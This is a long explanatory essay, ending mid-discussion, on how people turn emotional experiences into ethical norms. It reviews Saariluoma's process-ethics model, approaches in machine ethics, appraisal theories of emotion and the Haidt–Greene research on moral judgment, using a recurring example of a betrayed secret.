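# How people form ethical norms from emotion, thought and discussion, and whether machines could do the same

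## What ethical norms are and what machine ethics asks

Ethical norms are rules about what people ought to, may or must not do, which members of a group hold each other to. One example is "Do not betray confidences." Suppose someone passes on a friend's secret, and the friend finds out and is hurt. Only two or three people are involved, but the rule also covers secrets nobody has told yet and people who will never meet either friend. How does one hurtful episode lead to such a general rule?

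Philosophers have asked about the sources of norms since antiquity, and psychologists since the late nineteenth century. Computer scientists began asking more recently, as machines took over decisions that can harm people. In *Hume's Guillotine Resolved*, Pertti Saariluoma (2020) proposed that people form norms from episodes by combining what they understand, what they feel and what they say to one another. Saariluoma, who studies how people interact with technology at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, also thinks this process could guide the design of machines that work out their own ethical rules. His proposal uses some everyday words, such as "norm" and "emotion", that need defining first.

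### Norms, preferences, habits and laws

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, for whom and in which situations. These include rules against theft and promise-breaking, and rules about how close to stand to someone during a conversation. Saariluoma's *Hume's guillotine and intelligent technologies* (2021) covers an equally wide range, from the Finnish custom that guests at a coffee table should take the salty bread first and the cakes last, to the golden rule of treating others as you wish them to treat you. Keeping confidences falls somewhere between the two, as it is more serious than the coffee-table custom but applies less broadly than the golden rule.

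Researchers disagree about whether moral norms are really distinct from other norms. One influential account from developmental psychology holds that people judge moral rules to apply everywhere, regardless of what any authority says, and connect them with harm, welfare, justice and rights. The rule about secrets seems to fit this account, since a betrayed friend would feel no better if a teacher had declared gossip permissible for the day. Critics reply that the pattern appears only in certain cultures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some also argue that people evolved a psychology for norms in general, with no separate part for morality. A broad definition avoids having to settle this dispute, but findings about how people learn table manners then apply to the rule about secrets only to the extent that people learn both in similar ways.

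A norm differs from a preference in whom it binds. Someone who keeps quiet because they find gossip distasteful has a preference, and can drop it tomorrow without doing anything wrong. A norm, as Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024) explain in *Normativity*, sets a standard of correctness that persists whatever anyone happens to want at the moment, and it applies to every relevant person in equivalent circumstances, including oneself. It gives people a reason to act while presupposing that they could do otherwise, unlike a locked door, which stops them from leaving. The circumstances matter because norms usually hold only within a context. In Schmidt and Rakoczy's example, hitting is fine in a boxing match and forbidden in the street. Likewise, someone who repeats a friend's secret to a doctor in an emergency may have broken no norm.

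Habits are harder to tell apart from norms because the two can look identical from the outside. A man who hardly talks to anyone may never pass on a secret, but his silence is only a regularity in his behaviour. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called what this man lacks the "internal aspect". According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare on Hart's idea, people who see themselves as bound by a rule treat it as a reason to act and to apply sanctions. The difference shows when somebody deviates. If the silent man told a story about a neighbour, people who know him would be surprised and change what they expect of him, whereas they would blame a trusted friend who did the same.

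Blame can range from a disapproving look or open criticism to exclusion or violence. The Stanford entry also lists gossip as a punishment, which a group may well use against the person who betrayed a secret. People who adopt a norm usually want to enforce it as well as comply with it, and this shared pressure keeps the norm in place. Some theorists don't think every norm needs a rule in somebody's head. Some norms may emerge from recurring patterns of interaction, in which case Hart's internal aspect would explain less.

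Laws are rules that governments or other public institutions make and enforce. A norm can exist without a written text, a court or a date on which it took effect. The same rule can be both a law and a norm, like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, but a rule can easily be one without the other. Saariluoma treats lawmaking as one product of the wider social discussion from which norms come. A doctor who reveals a patient's secret may face legal penalties, while a friend who reveals a secret usually faces only the disapproval of other friends.

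### Cognition, emotion, valence and appraisal

Cognition covers perceiving, remembering, classifying and reasoning. In the episode of the secret, the friend uses it to recognise that others have heard the story, that only one person knew it, and that this person had promised to keep quiet. In Saariluoma's account, emotions rather than cognition make things good or bad, because they contain an evaluation of things and events in relation to the person who has them.

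The simplest property of an emotion is its valence, meaning whether it feels positive, like joy, or negative, like sorrow. Valence alone cannot distinguish a betrayed friend's anger from the betrayer's guilt, because both are negative, even though anger tends to lead to an accusation and guilt to an apology.

Psychologists explain why one feeling arises and not another through appraisal, the assessment of what a situation means for oneself or others. The friend whose secret got out will probably be furious if she thinks the leak was malicious. If it looks like a slip of the tongue, she may only be annoyed, and if she learns that the other person was trying to get help for her, she might even be grateful. The secret is equally public in all three cases, but her feeling changes with her understanding of how and why it got out. People also appraise what a situation means for others, which is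 why the person who told the secret still feels bad about the leak despite perhaps having lost nothing.

Saariluoma describes appraisal as the link between the cognitive and the emotional representation of a situation. He also claims that the content of a situation must be clear to a person before the corresponding emotion takes shape, so that someone must understand a situation as threatening before they can be afraid of it. This empirical claim is contestable, and it is a little hard to reconcile with his remark in the same paper that emotion is evolutionarily more basic than cognition.

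### Three questions to keep apart

A norm such as "do not betray confidences" raises three questions. The first is how people came to hold it, which is a matter of psychology and history, of what they felt, remembered, heard from their parents and saw others suffer for. The second is whether the norm is justified, that is, whether people really ought to keep confidences, and when. The third is whether a machine could follow such a norm or form it. *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) names the three corresponding fields: descriptive ethics, which studies the moral beliefs and behaviour that actually exist; normative ethics, which studies what is actually right and wrong; and machine ethics, which studies how to build ethical decision-making into computers and robots.

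Explaining how people acquired a norm does not show that they are right to hold it. The two are easily confused because a good account of a norm's origin can sound like a defence of it, but plenty of norms have no defence. Many persist although they are inefficient and widely unpopular, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*. The rule about secrets also has bad cases. A family that protects a violent member by staying silent is keeping a confidence, and its members may enforce that silence with great sincerity. A psychologist could trace how each of them learned to keep quiet without settling whether they should.

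The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that reason can determine what is true or false but cannot, alone, distinguish good from evil. The is-ought gap, or Hume's guillotine, is the claim, drawn from his work, that no statement about what ought to be follows from facts alone. For example, "the friend was hurt" is a fact. On this view, concluding that "one ought not to pass on secrets" requires a further premise, such as "one ought not to hurt friends".

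For a machine, forming a norm is very different from following one. Saariluoma uses the term "weak ethical AI" for systems that apply rules people have given them, such as a program that sorts applicants for health insurance by criteria its owners chose. Strong ethical AI would generate new and unforeseen ethical rules from data. He presents these as two main levels, though he also writes of "stronger forms" of ethical AI, which suggests that there are degrees. Hume's problem is serious for strong ethical AI, which has to get from facts to values, but it hardly affects weak ethical AI, because people supply the "ought" along with the rule.

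Saariluoma has changed his view on whether strong ethical AI is possible. *Ethics in designing intelligent systems*, an earlier conference paper he wrote with Jaana Leikas, already rejected Hume's separation of facts from norms, yet concluded that machines cannot initiate ethical rules. By 2021 he thought that stronger forms of ethical AI could help develop new ethics. Accepting his view of Hume is therefore not enough to show that a machine could form norms.

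### What machine ethics tries to build

Machine ethics is the study of how to design machines that take ethical considerations into account when they act. Susan Anderson, a pioneer of the field, says its goal is a machine whose decisions follow an ideal ethical principle or set of principles, in a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. This goal assumes that somebody can say which principles are ideal, so engineers who adopt it cannot leave the justification of those principles to philosophers.

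*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) describes four levels of ethical agent distinguished by the philosopher James Moor. An assembly-line robot has an ethical impact merely because it puts someone out of work. An aircraft's autopilot is implicitly ethical because its designers built it to bring passengers home safely, though its software contains no explicit ethics. Explicit ethical agents use ethical knowledge or reasoning when they decide. Full ethical agents can also make explicit judgments and justify them, and humans are the only accepted examples, partly because they have consciousness, free will and intentions. Most research in machine ethics concerns explicit agents.

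Researchers work on machine ethics for different reasons. Some fear the harm that autonomous machines could do. Others hope that trying to program an ethical theory will show where the theory is vague, and a few expect machines to behave better than people some day. Some people say that a machine should not act by itself where people disagree about the right course. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that inaction is also a moral choice, and that keeping autonomous cars off the road, for example, would mean accepting accidents that the cars could prevent.

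In 2005, Colin Allen and colleagues sorted the methods of machine ethics into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid ones. In the top-down approach, people choose an ethical theory or a list of rules and program it in. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from 1942, are a popular early example from fiction: a robot may not injure a human being, must obey orders that do not conflict with that, and must protect itself so far as the other two laws allow. MoralDM, a program by Morteza Dehghani and colleagues, is a working example. It weighs consequences unless a choice involves a "sacred value", in which case it reasons from duties and gives consequences less weight.

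Top-down rules have the advantage of being readable, but they leave a lot out. Awad and colleagues give the example of matching donated kidneys to patients. Several allocations can reach the same maximum number of transplants but save different people, so a program told to "give kidneys to as many people as possible" needs a further rule to choose between them. If its designers give priority to patients in better general health, the rule might push low-income patients down the list, because they tend to have more additional illnesses. "Do not betray confidences" would also be incomplete as code. A programmer would have to define a confidence, decide whether it expires, and foresee the emergency in which a doctor needs to know.

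The bottom-up route lets the machine learn from cases instead. Marcello Guarini trained a neural network, a program that adjusts its internal connections in response to examples, on moral dilemmas together with the answers he counted as correct. The trained network was meant to judge new dilemmas without anyone having to write down a rule. But it had difficulty when cases needed reclassifying, because it couldn't reflect on them adequately. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guarini conceded that learning from cases is not enough on its own. Hybrid systems such as LIDA, a broad computer model of human cognition, combine learning with reasoning from theory.

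Guarini's design also shows that a machine can learn while people still make the moral judgments. The people who labelled the dilemmas could do so only because they already had moral views. A similar network trained on a thousand stories about secrets might come to mark betrayals as accurately as the people who labelled the stories. It would have learned where those people draw the line without helping to decide that there should be one. This is closer to following norms than forming them, even though nobody programmed a rule. Researchers in the field have also paid little attention to norm formation so far. Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, but deliberately excluded some work, including simulations of artificial agents that explore how ethics might emerge.

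Human norm formation is an attractive pattern for machine ethics because no other process is known to have produced norms such as "do not betray confidences" without someone supplying them beforehand. Children can also learn much of what they need to know about local norms without anyone setting out to teach them. Awad and colleagues add an argument from the study of vision. The neuroscientist David Marr set out to describe seeing, with mathematical precision, as a step-by-step transformation of one kind of information into another. Work in that spirit helped engineers build machines that recognise objects, and the attempt to build them suggested new hypotheses about the human eye and brain. A similarly exact description of moral judgment might help engineers build machines that make moral judgments, and building them might suggest new hypotheses about how people do so.

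The analogy is weaker when it comes to checking results. Engineers can check whether a street sign reported by a vision system is really there, but they have no comparable way to check a moral verdict. A machine that faithfully copied how people form norms would presumably copy their failures too, including the family that protects its violent member. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection to both MoralDM, whose makers counted the majority's decisions as correct, and the hybrid approach behind LIDA, because each describes how people judge without establishing how a machine should judge.

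Awad and colleagues offer a partial answer in reflective equilibrium, the practice of adjusting principles and considered judgments against each other until they cohere. In the kidney case, designers who discovered that the health rule disadvantages poorer patients would revise it, so people's first judgments are only a starting point. A group that argues over its rules about secrets does something similar, but less methodically. If people form norms partly through this kind of revision, an engineer who copies only their verdicts leaves out the process that corrects those verdicts.

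## Saariluoma's model of how experience becomes a norm

Saariluoma is more interested in how people reach ethical verdicts than in the verdicts themselves. He calls the whole path from an experience to a shared rule the ethical information process. He described it in his 2020 paper and again, often in the same words, in his 2021 paper. He doesn't number the steps, but five are easy to pick out.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
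|---|---|---|
| Action | Something a person does | A new situation |
| Cognition | The action and the situation | A mental representation of both and of how one led to the other |
| Appraisal | The situation as the person understands it | A valence, positive or negative |
| Memory | The action, the situation and the valence | A primary ethical schema |
| Social discourse | The schemas of many people | Shared norms, some of which become laws |

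One person can get through the first four steps in an afternoon. The last takes a group, and sometimes generations.

### From an action to a schema

Suppose a man's friend loses her job and asks him not to tell anyone, but he tells a colleague. The colleague mentions it to someone else, the friend hears about it, and she stops answering the man's messages. His action, telling the colleague, has led to a situation in which his friend no longer trusts him.

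Cognition has to record both and connect them. In Saariluoma's account, it registers the actions and thoughts that led a person to a situation and stores them in memory. The man could easily miss the link between telling the secret and his friend's silence. If he assumes that his friend is just busy, or that the colleague heard the news elsewhere, he will learn nothing about secrets from the episode.

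Appraisal then gives the situation a valence. The man feels guilty and his friend feels angry, so the valence is negative for both. The man may have enjoyed the telling, but in the model an action's value depends on the situation it leads to. He therefore has to associate the bad feeling about the result with an act that felt fine at the time. Saariluoma writes that people learn such associations from experience, but doesn't explain how a feeling about the result becomes linked to the act.

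Memory stores the action, the situation and the valence together, and this remembered link is the primary ethical schema. In psychology, a schema is a piece of organised knowledge that people bring to new situations. Saariluoma likewise thinks that people use the schemas in their long-term memory to interpret new situations. When another friend asks the man to keep a secret, he already knows what could happen.

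So far, the model applies equally well to memories that nobody would call ethical, such as the memory of being burnt by a hot pan. Saariluoma nevertheless writes that such memories include reasons why people should avoid or pursue particular types of action, and whether those actions are allowed or forbidden. Getting from one bad week to a norm like this takes two large steps. The man has to generalise from telling one secret to telling secrets in general, and go from thinking that it went badly to thinking that it is forbidden.

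Saariluoma (2020), in *Hume's Guillotine in Designing Ethically Intelligent Technologies*, separated these steps a little better. People first attach feelings to situations. Because situations are consequences of actions, people can then define rules about whether typical actions are acceptable. Discussion afterwards produces general ethical rules. In this model, the man forms a rule about a type of action before anyone argues about it. The two main papers do not treat this middle step separately, although it extends the rule beyond one friend and one secret.

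### From a schema to a norm

Social discourse includes conversations between friends, board meetings, social media, academic disputes and parliamentary debates. People bring their own schemas to it and propose rules. In Saariluoma's account, which here follows the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they keep the rules they can support with arguments and reject the rest. They may later replace a rule if historical changes have undermined the arguments for it.

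In the example, the friend complains to the people they both know, and one of them remembers something similar happening to her. The man defends himself by saying that he was worried about his friend and thought the colleague might know of a vacancy. After some argument, the group settles on the rule that you shouldn't pass on what people tell you in confidence unless they are in danger and you are trying to get help. That exception came out of the argument and was in nobody's schema beforehand, which is a good reason to treat discourse as a separate step and not just as the way schemas spread.

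Lawmaking is a more formal kind of discourse, which a democracy organises differently from a dictatorship. At this stage, rules such as the one about patients' secrets gain legal penalties.

Saariluoma places this process within "forms of life", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He uses it for any social group that organises its members' actions around a system of rules, such as a family, a sports club or Catholics observing Holy Week. A form of life gives people rules to follow, and their discussions gradually change those rules. The process is therefore circular, and the man and his friend would have started with some inherited idea of what a secret is. A purely individual schema, formed before any contact with norms, is probably rare outside early childhood.

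It is less clear whether the model describes how groups behave or how they should. Saariluoma wrote in 2020 that people "ideally" assess ideas by their arguments, and in 2021 that they "often" do, adding that replacing old rules can be very violent. But both papers state without qualification that people will reject, through discourse, any rule that lacks supporting arguments. As a description, this is too optimistic. The family that stays silent about a violent member may keep its rule for decades because nobody dares to ask for the argument behind it.

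### Doctors who gave up smoking, and the coronavirus

One of Saariluoma's two real-life examples is smoking. After researchers linked smoking to lung cancer, a finding he dates to the early 1960s, doctors in particular gave it up. He concludes that facts clearly had a meaningful connection to how people decided to act.

The example fits the first part of the model, with smoking as the action, cancer as the situation and a negative valence. But presumably most of the doctors who stopped smoking had never had lung cancer and knew about it from research or their patients. A person must therefore also be able to build a schema from other people's experiences and the fear of going through the same thing. This adjustment makes the model more plausible, since plenty of people know that betraying a friend is bad without having done it.

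It is a weak example of norm formation, though. A doctor who stops smoking because he doesn't want to die has changed a habit for his own benefit. He wrongs nobody if he starts again, and his colleagues have no particular reason to blame him. A rule against smoking around patients would have been a better example. Saariluoma doesn't discuss such a rule, and he gives no figures on how many doctors stopped or why.

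The coronavirus example covers more of the process. Governments closed schools, borders and restaurants very quickly. Saariluoma explains that the facts came from experience around the world, especially in China. People used emotional analysis to understand what the illness did to its victims, cognition to select effective responses, and administrative and parliamentary discourse to turn the resulting norms into laws. The laws applied to everyone, including people who had never met a patient.

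Saariluoma counts the pandemic regulations as ethical norms, which blurs the difference between a norm and a law. A border closure is a legal measure even if nobody blames people for trying to cross. The pandemic also gave people strongly negative experiences that supported opposite policies. Patients' struggle to breathe was a reason to close restaurants, while the loss of a restaurant was a reason for its owner to oppose closures. Governments had to decide which mattered more. Saariluoma acknowledges that the measures limited everyday life, but he goes from the facts about the illness to the rules without weighing these experiences against each other.

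### Process ethics

Saariluoma calls his approach "process ethics", an ethics based on studying how people create values in real life. It draws heavily on Edvard Westermarck, a Finnish philosopher and sociologist who in the early twentieth century published a large work on the origin and development of moral ideas. Westermarck wanted to know how people in different cultures understood the rules of marriage, so he studied the morals they lived by instead of setting rules himself.

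Saariluoma keeps this interest in real life, but wants to know how people create norms, whereas Westermarck studied the norms they have. A study of secrets using Westermarck's approach might compare who may tell what to whom in several societies. A study in process ethics would follow one group of friends through the quarrel that produced their rule about secrets. Saariluoma describes the result as an empirical model of metaethical processes. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true.

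Saariluoma's practical example is the care of elderly people. He suggests that designers of technology for a care unit look at how the staff actually care for people and which norms they follow every day, rather than start from academic norms about the right kind of care. He also wants researchers to do more than observe, because he thinks those who understand how people create values can improve the process by contributing empirical information.

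To improve a process, however, you need a standard. Suppose the staff have come to believe that residents should be in bed by seven, mainly because it makes the evening shift easier. Process ethics could explain how that norm came about, but a designer who wants to change it also needs a view of how the residents ought to live. Saariluoma has such a view. He writes that ethical design should move from the prevailing values to ones that improve the quality of human life. But he brings that aim to the study of the process and does not derive it from the study.

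### Weak and strong ethical AI, and the range between them

*Designing ethical AI in the shadow of Hume's guillotine* (Saariluoma and Leikas, 2020) left open whether strong ethical AI, which generates its own rules, was possible. If Hume was right, it could not exist. Later that year, Saariluoma argued that Hume was wrong to set emotion against cognition, and he began to describe weak and strong ethical AI as two ends of a spectrum. A system's position depends on how far it can create new ethical norms without human involvement.

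At the weak end, designers define the situations in which a norm applies and the facts a program can use to recognise them. In Saariluoma's example, a program removes an underage applicant for a driving licence from the queue and tells him to return a year later. Saariluoma compares such rules to a chess program's heuristics, the rules of thumb that help it choose among millions of legal moves. For secrets, the equivalent might be a messaging app that refuses to forward anything marked "private".

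A somewhat stronger system would search data for unknown causes of suffering. Saariluoma points out that people have long done this. The sociologist Émile Durkheim found a link between religion and suicide, and later researchers found one between smoking and lung cancer. Saariluoma sees no logical obstacle to machines finding more such links, and he calls this kind of system "machine-supported AI". Such a program might discover from personnel records that employees whose medical details leaked were unusually likely to resign. That finding might be a good reason for a new rule, but people would already have decided that driving employees out is bad.

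Saariluoma's next proposal gives the machine a larger role. Researchers would first record how people respond to different types of situation and use the responses to classify some as emotionally negative. A program would then search for new combinations of the features that cause bad experiences, and link these combinations to the actions that produce them. It might find, for example, that people are upset when friends pass on two harmless facts that together would let anyone guess a secret, though the friends may never have had a rule about that. The machine would put together all the parts of a primary ethical schema, but the valence would still come from human reactions.

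Saariluoma is much vaguer about the strong end, where a system would create norms without any human involvement. He says machines can use "different approaches", which he doesn't name, to analyse the valences typical of situations. They could also analyse general social attitudes and so gradually become more autonomous. In 2021, he went further and wrote that "partially strong AI is already a reality", on the grounds that statistical analysis, forecasting and network communication help people regulate their conduct. This is a very low bar, which Durkheim's statistical tables would also have met.

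Saariluoma himself had raised a further difficulty. *Ethics in designing intelligent systems* had rejected machine-made rules because, it claimed, no formal language can deal with relevance. The 2021 paper repeats the point in its earlier pages, saying that mathematics provides no grounds for deciding which elements of a set matter in a particular domain, so people have to decide. Saariluoma adds that good design can often solve the problem within a specific domain, but a program looking for harmful combinations faces it immediately. The man told the secret on a Tuesday, over lunch, to a colleague, about a job, after promising not to. Somebody has to choose which of these details the program records, and that choice limits the rules it can find. Saariluoma never explains how this fits with his more hopeful view of strong ethical AI.

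### The need for human acceptance

In both papers, a machine may construct a primary ethical schema, but people must decide through discourse whether it is valid. Saariluoma thinks machines could warn people about risks and suggest other courses of action, while people make the final decision. He sees people's differing values as the main problem, and finds it hard to imagine how a machine could settle those differences for them.

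If a norm exists only once people have accepted it, then even strong ethical AI can only propose norms, which makes it a more modest idea than it first appears. The same condition applies to people, since a person's private schema is not a norm either. The friend who lost her job also had to persuade the others, but she could explain what had hurt her, answer the man's excuses, and accept an exception when he had a point. Saariluoma's machine only contributes a schema, which people then argue about.

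He also doesn't say what counts as acceptance. It could mean a vote in parliament, approval by an ethics committee, or merely a lack of complaints. The difference matters because people might adopt a machine's rule out of respect for the machine, without examining the rule.

Henrikki Salo-Pöntinen (2021), a colleague of Saariluoma's at Jyväskylä, wants public discussion to begin earlier than it does in Saariluoma's proposals. Writing in *AI Ethics*, he treats present AI as a weak form of intelligence with no will or moral agency, whose goals always come from human operators. He argues that a handful of developers cannot know what large populations need and want, so he makes societal discussion central to deciding what AI should achieve. In Saariluoma's proposals, people mainly judge what the machine has already found. By then its designers have chosen the data and the kinds of harm to look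 for, so a group that debates only the results has missed some of the most important decisions. The two positions are compatible, but Saariluoma's condition would be stronger if it also covered those choices.

### Gaps in the model

The model seems to have attracted little published criticism, but the papers leave clear gaps. For example, Saariluoma provides no algorithm, so a programmer would still have to work out how to represent a situation, how many bad episodes justify a general rule, and what to do when telling a secret once turned out well. The closest thing to a mechanism is a remark in the 2021 paper that one can code the ethical values of situations and teach machines to avoid painful states and seek rewarding ones. Saariluoma credits this idea to Alan Turing, who proposed it in 1948, but does not develop it.

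Saariluoma's papers build on existing psychology, philosophy and history, and report no experiments, interviews or other new data. This matters more because he presents the process as the way people actually create norms, rather than only analysing concepts. Whether people store action, situation and feeling together, and whether such memories influence public argument, are empirical questions that he leaves to other research.

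The model also has no rule for weighing conflicting feelings. Suppose the man enjoyed telling the secret and the colleague enjoyed hearing it, but the friend was humiliated. Then an acquaintance who had heard the news offered her a job. Someone could add up the feelings, give priority to the worst, or ignore the pleasure of gossip, and each method might lead to a different norm. Saariluoma leaves such conflicts to social discourse, but he describes what discourse produces in much more detail than how people use it to choose a norm.

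A more basic question is whose feelings count at all. Saariluoma defines valence as a measure of how good or bad something is from an individual's point of view. A man who passes on secrets and never gets caught may learn only that people enjoy his company. The group will form a norm against what he does only if the people he betrayed find out, speak up and get a hearing. Small children and care-home residents with severe dementia can't do that. A program that registers human reactions might detect their distress, but only if its designers had thought to record it.

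## How understanding and feeling combine in a moral judgment

Saariluoma says little about how appraisal turns an understanding of a situation into a feeling, or how anyone could tell whether the feeling affects the judgment. The guilt felt by the man who told his colleague about his friend's job loss might lead him to conclude that he did wrong, or he might feel guilty because he has already reached that conclusion. If people always reach the conclusion first, guilt adds nothing to the judgment, and ethics could in principle do without it.

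### Appraisal as a series of checks

The Dutch psychologist Nico Frijda described appraisal step by step in *The Emotions* (1986). A person takes in an event and compares it with their concerns, Frijda's word for the goals, attachments and values they care about. They then assess how serious the situation is and what they can do about it, and become ready to act, for instance to attack, withdraw or make amends. An event that touches none of a person's concerns produces no emotion. The friend who lost her job wanted to decide who knew, so hearing the news from a stranger upsets her. Someone who had already announced it online would hardly mind.

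Frijda explained why an event produces an emotion. *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988), by Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, focuses more on which emotion it produces. In their scheme, which programmers later built into software, people judge events by their goals, actions by their standards and objects by their tastes. The friend is distressed because the leak harms her, and she reproaches the man because he broke a promise. Ortony and colleagues define anger as this combination of distress and reproach. They define pity as displeasure at an event that is bad for someone else, whether or not anyone is to blame.

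People can also apply their standards to themselves. The man reproaches himself for telling the secret, and if the result also upsets him, he feels remorse. Ortony and colleagues classify both guilt and shame as self-reproach, but many other psychologists separate them, usually by saying that guilt concerns what a person did and shame concerns what kind of person they are.

| Who is judging | Is anyone harmed? | Who caused it, and on purpose? | Does the act break a standard? | Likely feeling |
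|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friend | Yes, she is | The man, knowingly | Yes, he had promised | Anger |
| The man | Yes, his friend | He did, knowingly | Yes | Guilt |
| The man | Yes, his friend | He did, and he thinks it is typical of him | Yes, and he falls short of it as a person | Shame |
| An acquaintance | Yes, the friend | Nobody, as far as she knows | No | Pity |

Appraisal is less orderly than the table makes it look. People can make several of these checks at once, mostly without noticing, and they revise the answers as they learn more. Emotion can also affect the appraisal. A friend who is already furious may quickly decide that the man did it on purpose, so we can't tell from a link between anger and perceived malice which came first.

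A further problem with deriving norms from feelings is that some feelings presuppose norms. In the scheme of Ortony and colleagues, reproach requires a standard, so the friend can't be angry with the man in their sense unless she already thinks that people should keep promises. Her anger may spread or strengthen that norm, but it can't be the original source. Distress is a better candidate because it requires only a goal. A small child who has never heard of keeping secrets can still be upset when everyone laughs at something she told one person.

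### Intention, cause and outcome in one case

Suppose the story about the job varies in two ways. Either the man wants to embarrass his friend, or he believes she has already told everyone. Either the news gets back to her and hurts her, or the colleague tells nobody and she never finds out.

| | The friend is hurt | The friend never finds out |
|---|---|---|
| **He wants to embarrass her** | Successful malice | Failed malice |
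| **He thinks everyone knows** | Harmful mistake | Harmless mistake |

Almost everyone would agree that successful malice is the worst of the four and the harmless mistake the least bad. Failed malice and the harmful mistake are harder to rank. An observer can reproach someone for failed malice but has no harm to be distressed about, whereas the harmful mistake causes distress but leaves little to reproach. Someone who judged only by results would condemn the harmful mistake but not the failed malice.

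In *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics*, Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues (2024) measured how much each of these factors counts. They analysed the answers of 144 French psychology students, who each read 60 short stories about someone doing something wrong. Depending on the block of stories, students rated either how wrong the behaviour was or how much blame the person deserved, from 0 to 6. They gave one rating after learning whether the person had acted intentionally, and another after learning what had happened. The person had caused harm in some stories, while in others the harm had an independent cause or there was no harm.

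Before they knew the outcome, the students gave intentional acts an average of 4.44 and unintentional ones 1.49. Once they knew it, intention still made a difference of about 2.5 points. Verdicts averaged 3.72 when the person had caused harm, 2.82 when the harm had another cause, and 2.49 when there was no harm. These averages imply that a failed attempt to cause harm is judged a little over a point more harshly than a harmful mistake. Intention counts for about twice as much as causing harm, but people still judge an honest mistake more harshly when it turns out badly.

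The American psychologist Fiery Cushman argued in 2008 that people make moral judgments through two competing processes, one concerned with what a person believed and wanted, the other with what the person caused. He proposed that judgments of wrongness depend almost entirely on beliefs and desires, whereas judgments of blame and punishment also depend on whether the person caused harm. In Gaboriaud and colleagues' three-input model, people use intention, outcome and causation for both kinds of judgment, but give intention more weight when judging wrongness, and outcome and causation more weight when assigning blame.

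Their data support only part of this. Causing the harm added 0.98 points to blame and 0.82 to wrongness, a small but real difference. The differences for intention and outcome went in the predicted direction but could easily be due to chance. Asking the same students for both kinds of verdict may have led them to treat the two questions as one.

Gaboriaud and colleagues also recorded how the students moved the mouse towards their answers. In the second round, intention influenced the movement almost from the start, while outcome and causation had a stable influence only from about 60 per cent of the way through. The students had read about the intention in the previous round, so the timing may only reflect the order in which they got the information, not a tendency to think about intention first.

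A bad result can also change how people understand the act that led to it. Gaboriaud and colleagues discuss a study in which Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery showed different outcomes to different groups of people. Those who read about the unlucky outcome judged the person more harshly, almost entirely because they thought the person had been more negligent. When the same people saw both outcomes, the outcome affected only their judgments about punishment. Similarly, someone who hears that the friend cried for a week may decide that the man should have checked whether the news was public, even though he knew the same amount in the version where nothing happened.

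All this strongly suggests that people must understand the case to judge it. But the students in these experiments reported only their verdicts and not their feelings, so we can't tell whether learning that the man acted out of malice changes the verdict directly or by making people angry.

### Haidt and Greene on what feeling does

For much of the late twentieth century, the leading theory of moral judgment was Lawrence Kohlberg's, which gave reasoning the main role and emotion a minor one. Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model reversed these roles in 2001. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) quotes his claim that "moral intuitions (including moral emotions) come first and directly cause moral judgments". In his model, reasoning usually comes afterwards, if it happens at all, and justifies a verdict already reached. The model is social because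 people offer these justifications to one another, which can trigger new intuitions in their listeners.

In the example, the friend hears that her secret is out and immediately knows that the man has wronged her. She starts listing reasons, such as his promise and the risk to her job search, only when he defends himself. If he answered them all, she would probably still think he had wronged her and look for another reason. Haidt had some evidence that people make judgments like this. In a 1993 study with Silvia Koller and Maria Dias, he found that people treated certain disgusting but harmless acts as moral offences. One story in the study was about having sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it.

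Haidt counted both intuitions and the appraisals involved in emotions as forms of cognition, and contrasted them with slow, deliberate reasoning. He did not equate intuition with emotion, which makes his model harder to refute. If someone showed that a particular emotion has no effect on moral verdicts, he could reply that intuition produced the verdicts. His claim about moral emotions is easier to test.

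Joshua Greene and colleagues gave feeling a narrower role. They began with a puzzle about a runaway trolley. In the switch case, the trolley is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a siding, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a very large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both actions kill one person and save five, yet people approve of pulling the lever more often than of pushing the man.

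Greene's explanation is that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a strong emotional reaction, while the thought of pulling a lever does not. He developed this into a dual-process theory of moral judgment. A fast emotional process typically supports deontological judgments, which treat certain acts as wrong whatever their results. A slower reasoning process typically supports utilitarian judgments, which favour the best overall result. When the two processes conflict, reasoning has to overcome the feeling. If the man told the secret because he thought his friend might harm herself, an observer could be torn in the same way between disliking the betrayal and seeing the good it did.

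Haidt's view implies that a change in feeling should generally change people's moral verdicts, even when the facts stay the same. On Greene's view, people with weaker feelings should be more willing to push the man but not much more willing to pull the lever, and a distracting task should make utilitarian answers slower or less common.

Greene's early evidence came from brain scans and response times. In 2001, his team found that areas then associated with emotion were more active when people considered cases like the footbridge. People who approved of the act in these cases also took longer to answer, as though they had to overcome a feeling first. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) argue in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that neither finding supports the theory very well. Those brain areas take part in many other tasks, so their activity doesn't prove that people felt an emotion. The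 delay came from a small number of dilemmas in which almost everyone rejected the act, and it disappeared when other researchers left those out.

Later experiments had mixed results. Greene's team found that a distracting task slowed utilitarian answers, as predicted, but didn't make them rarer. A much larger study, with over 1,400 participants, found that neither distraction nor time pressure changed how often people gave utilitarian answers. In another experiment, people gave an immediate answer and then a considered one. Both were utilitarian in about 74 per cent of cases, so people often gave the supposedly slow answer immediately.

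Quinlan and Cohen also object to how researchers classify the answers. When someone chooses to save the five, the experimenter records a utilitarian judgment and infers utilitarian reasoning. But the participant may have answered at random, made a mistake, or wondered what a brave person would do. Five professional philosophers examined a widely used set of dilemmas and thought that fewer than half offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

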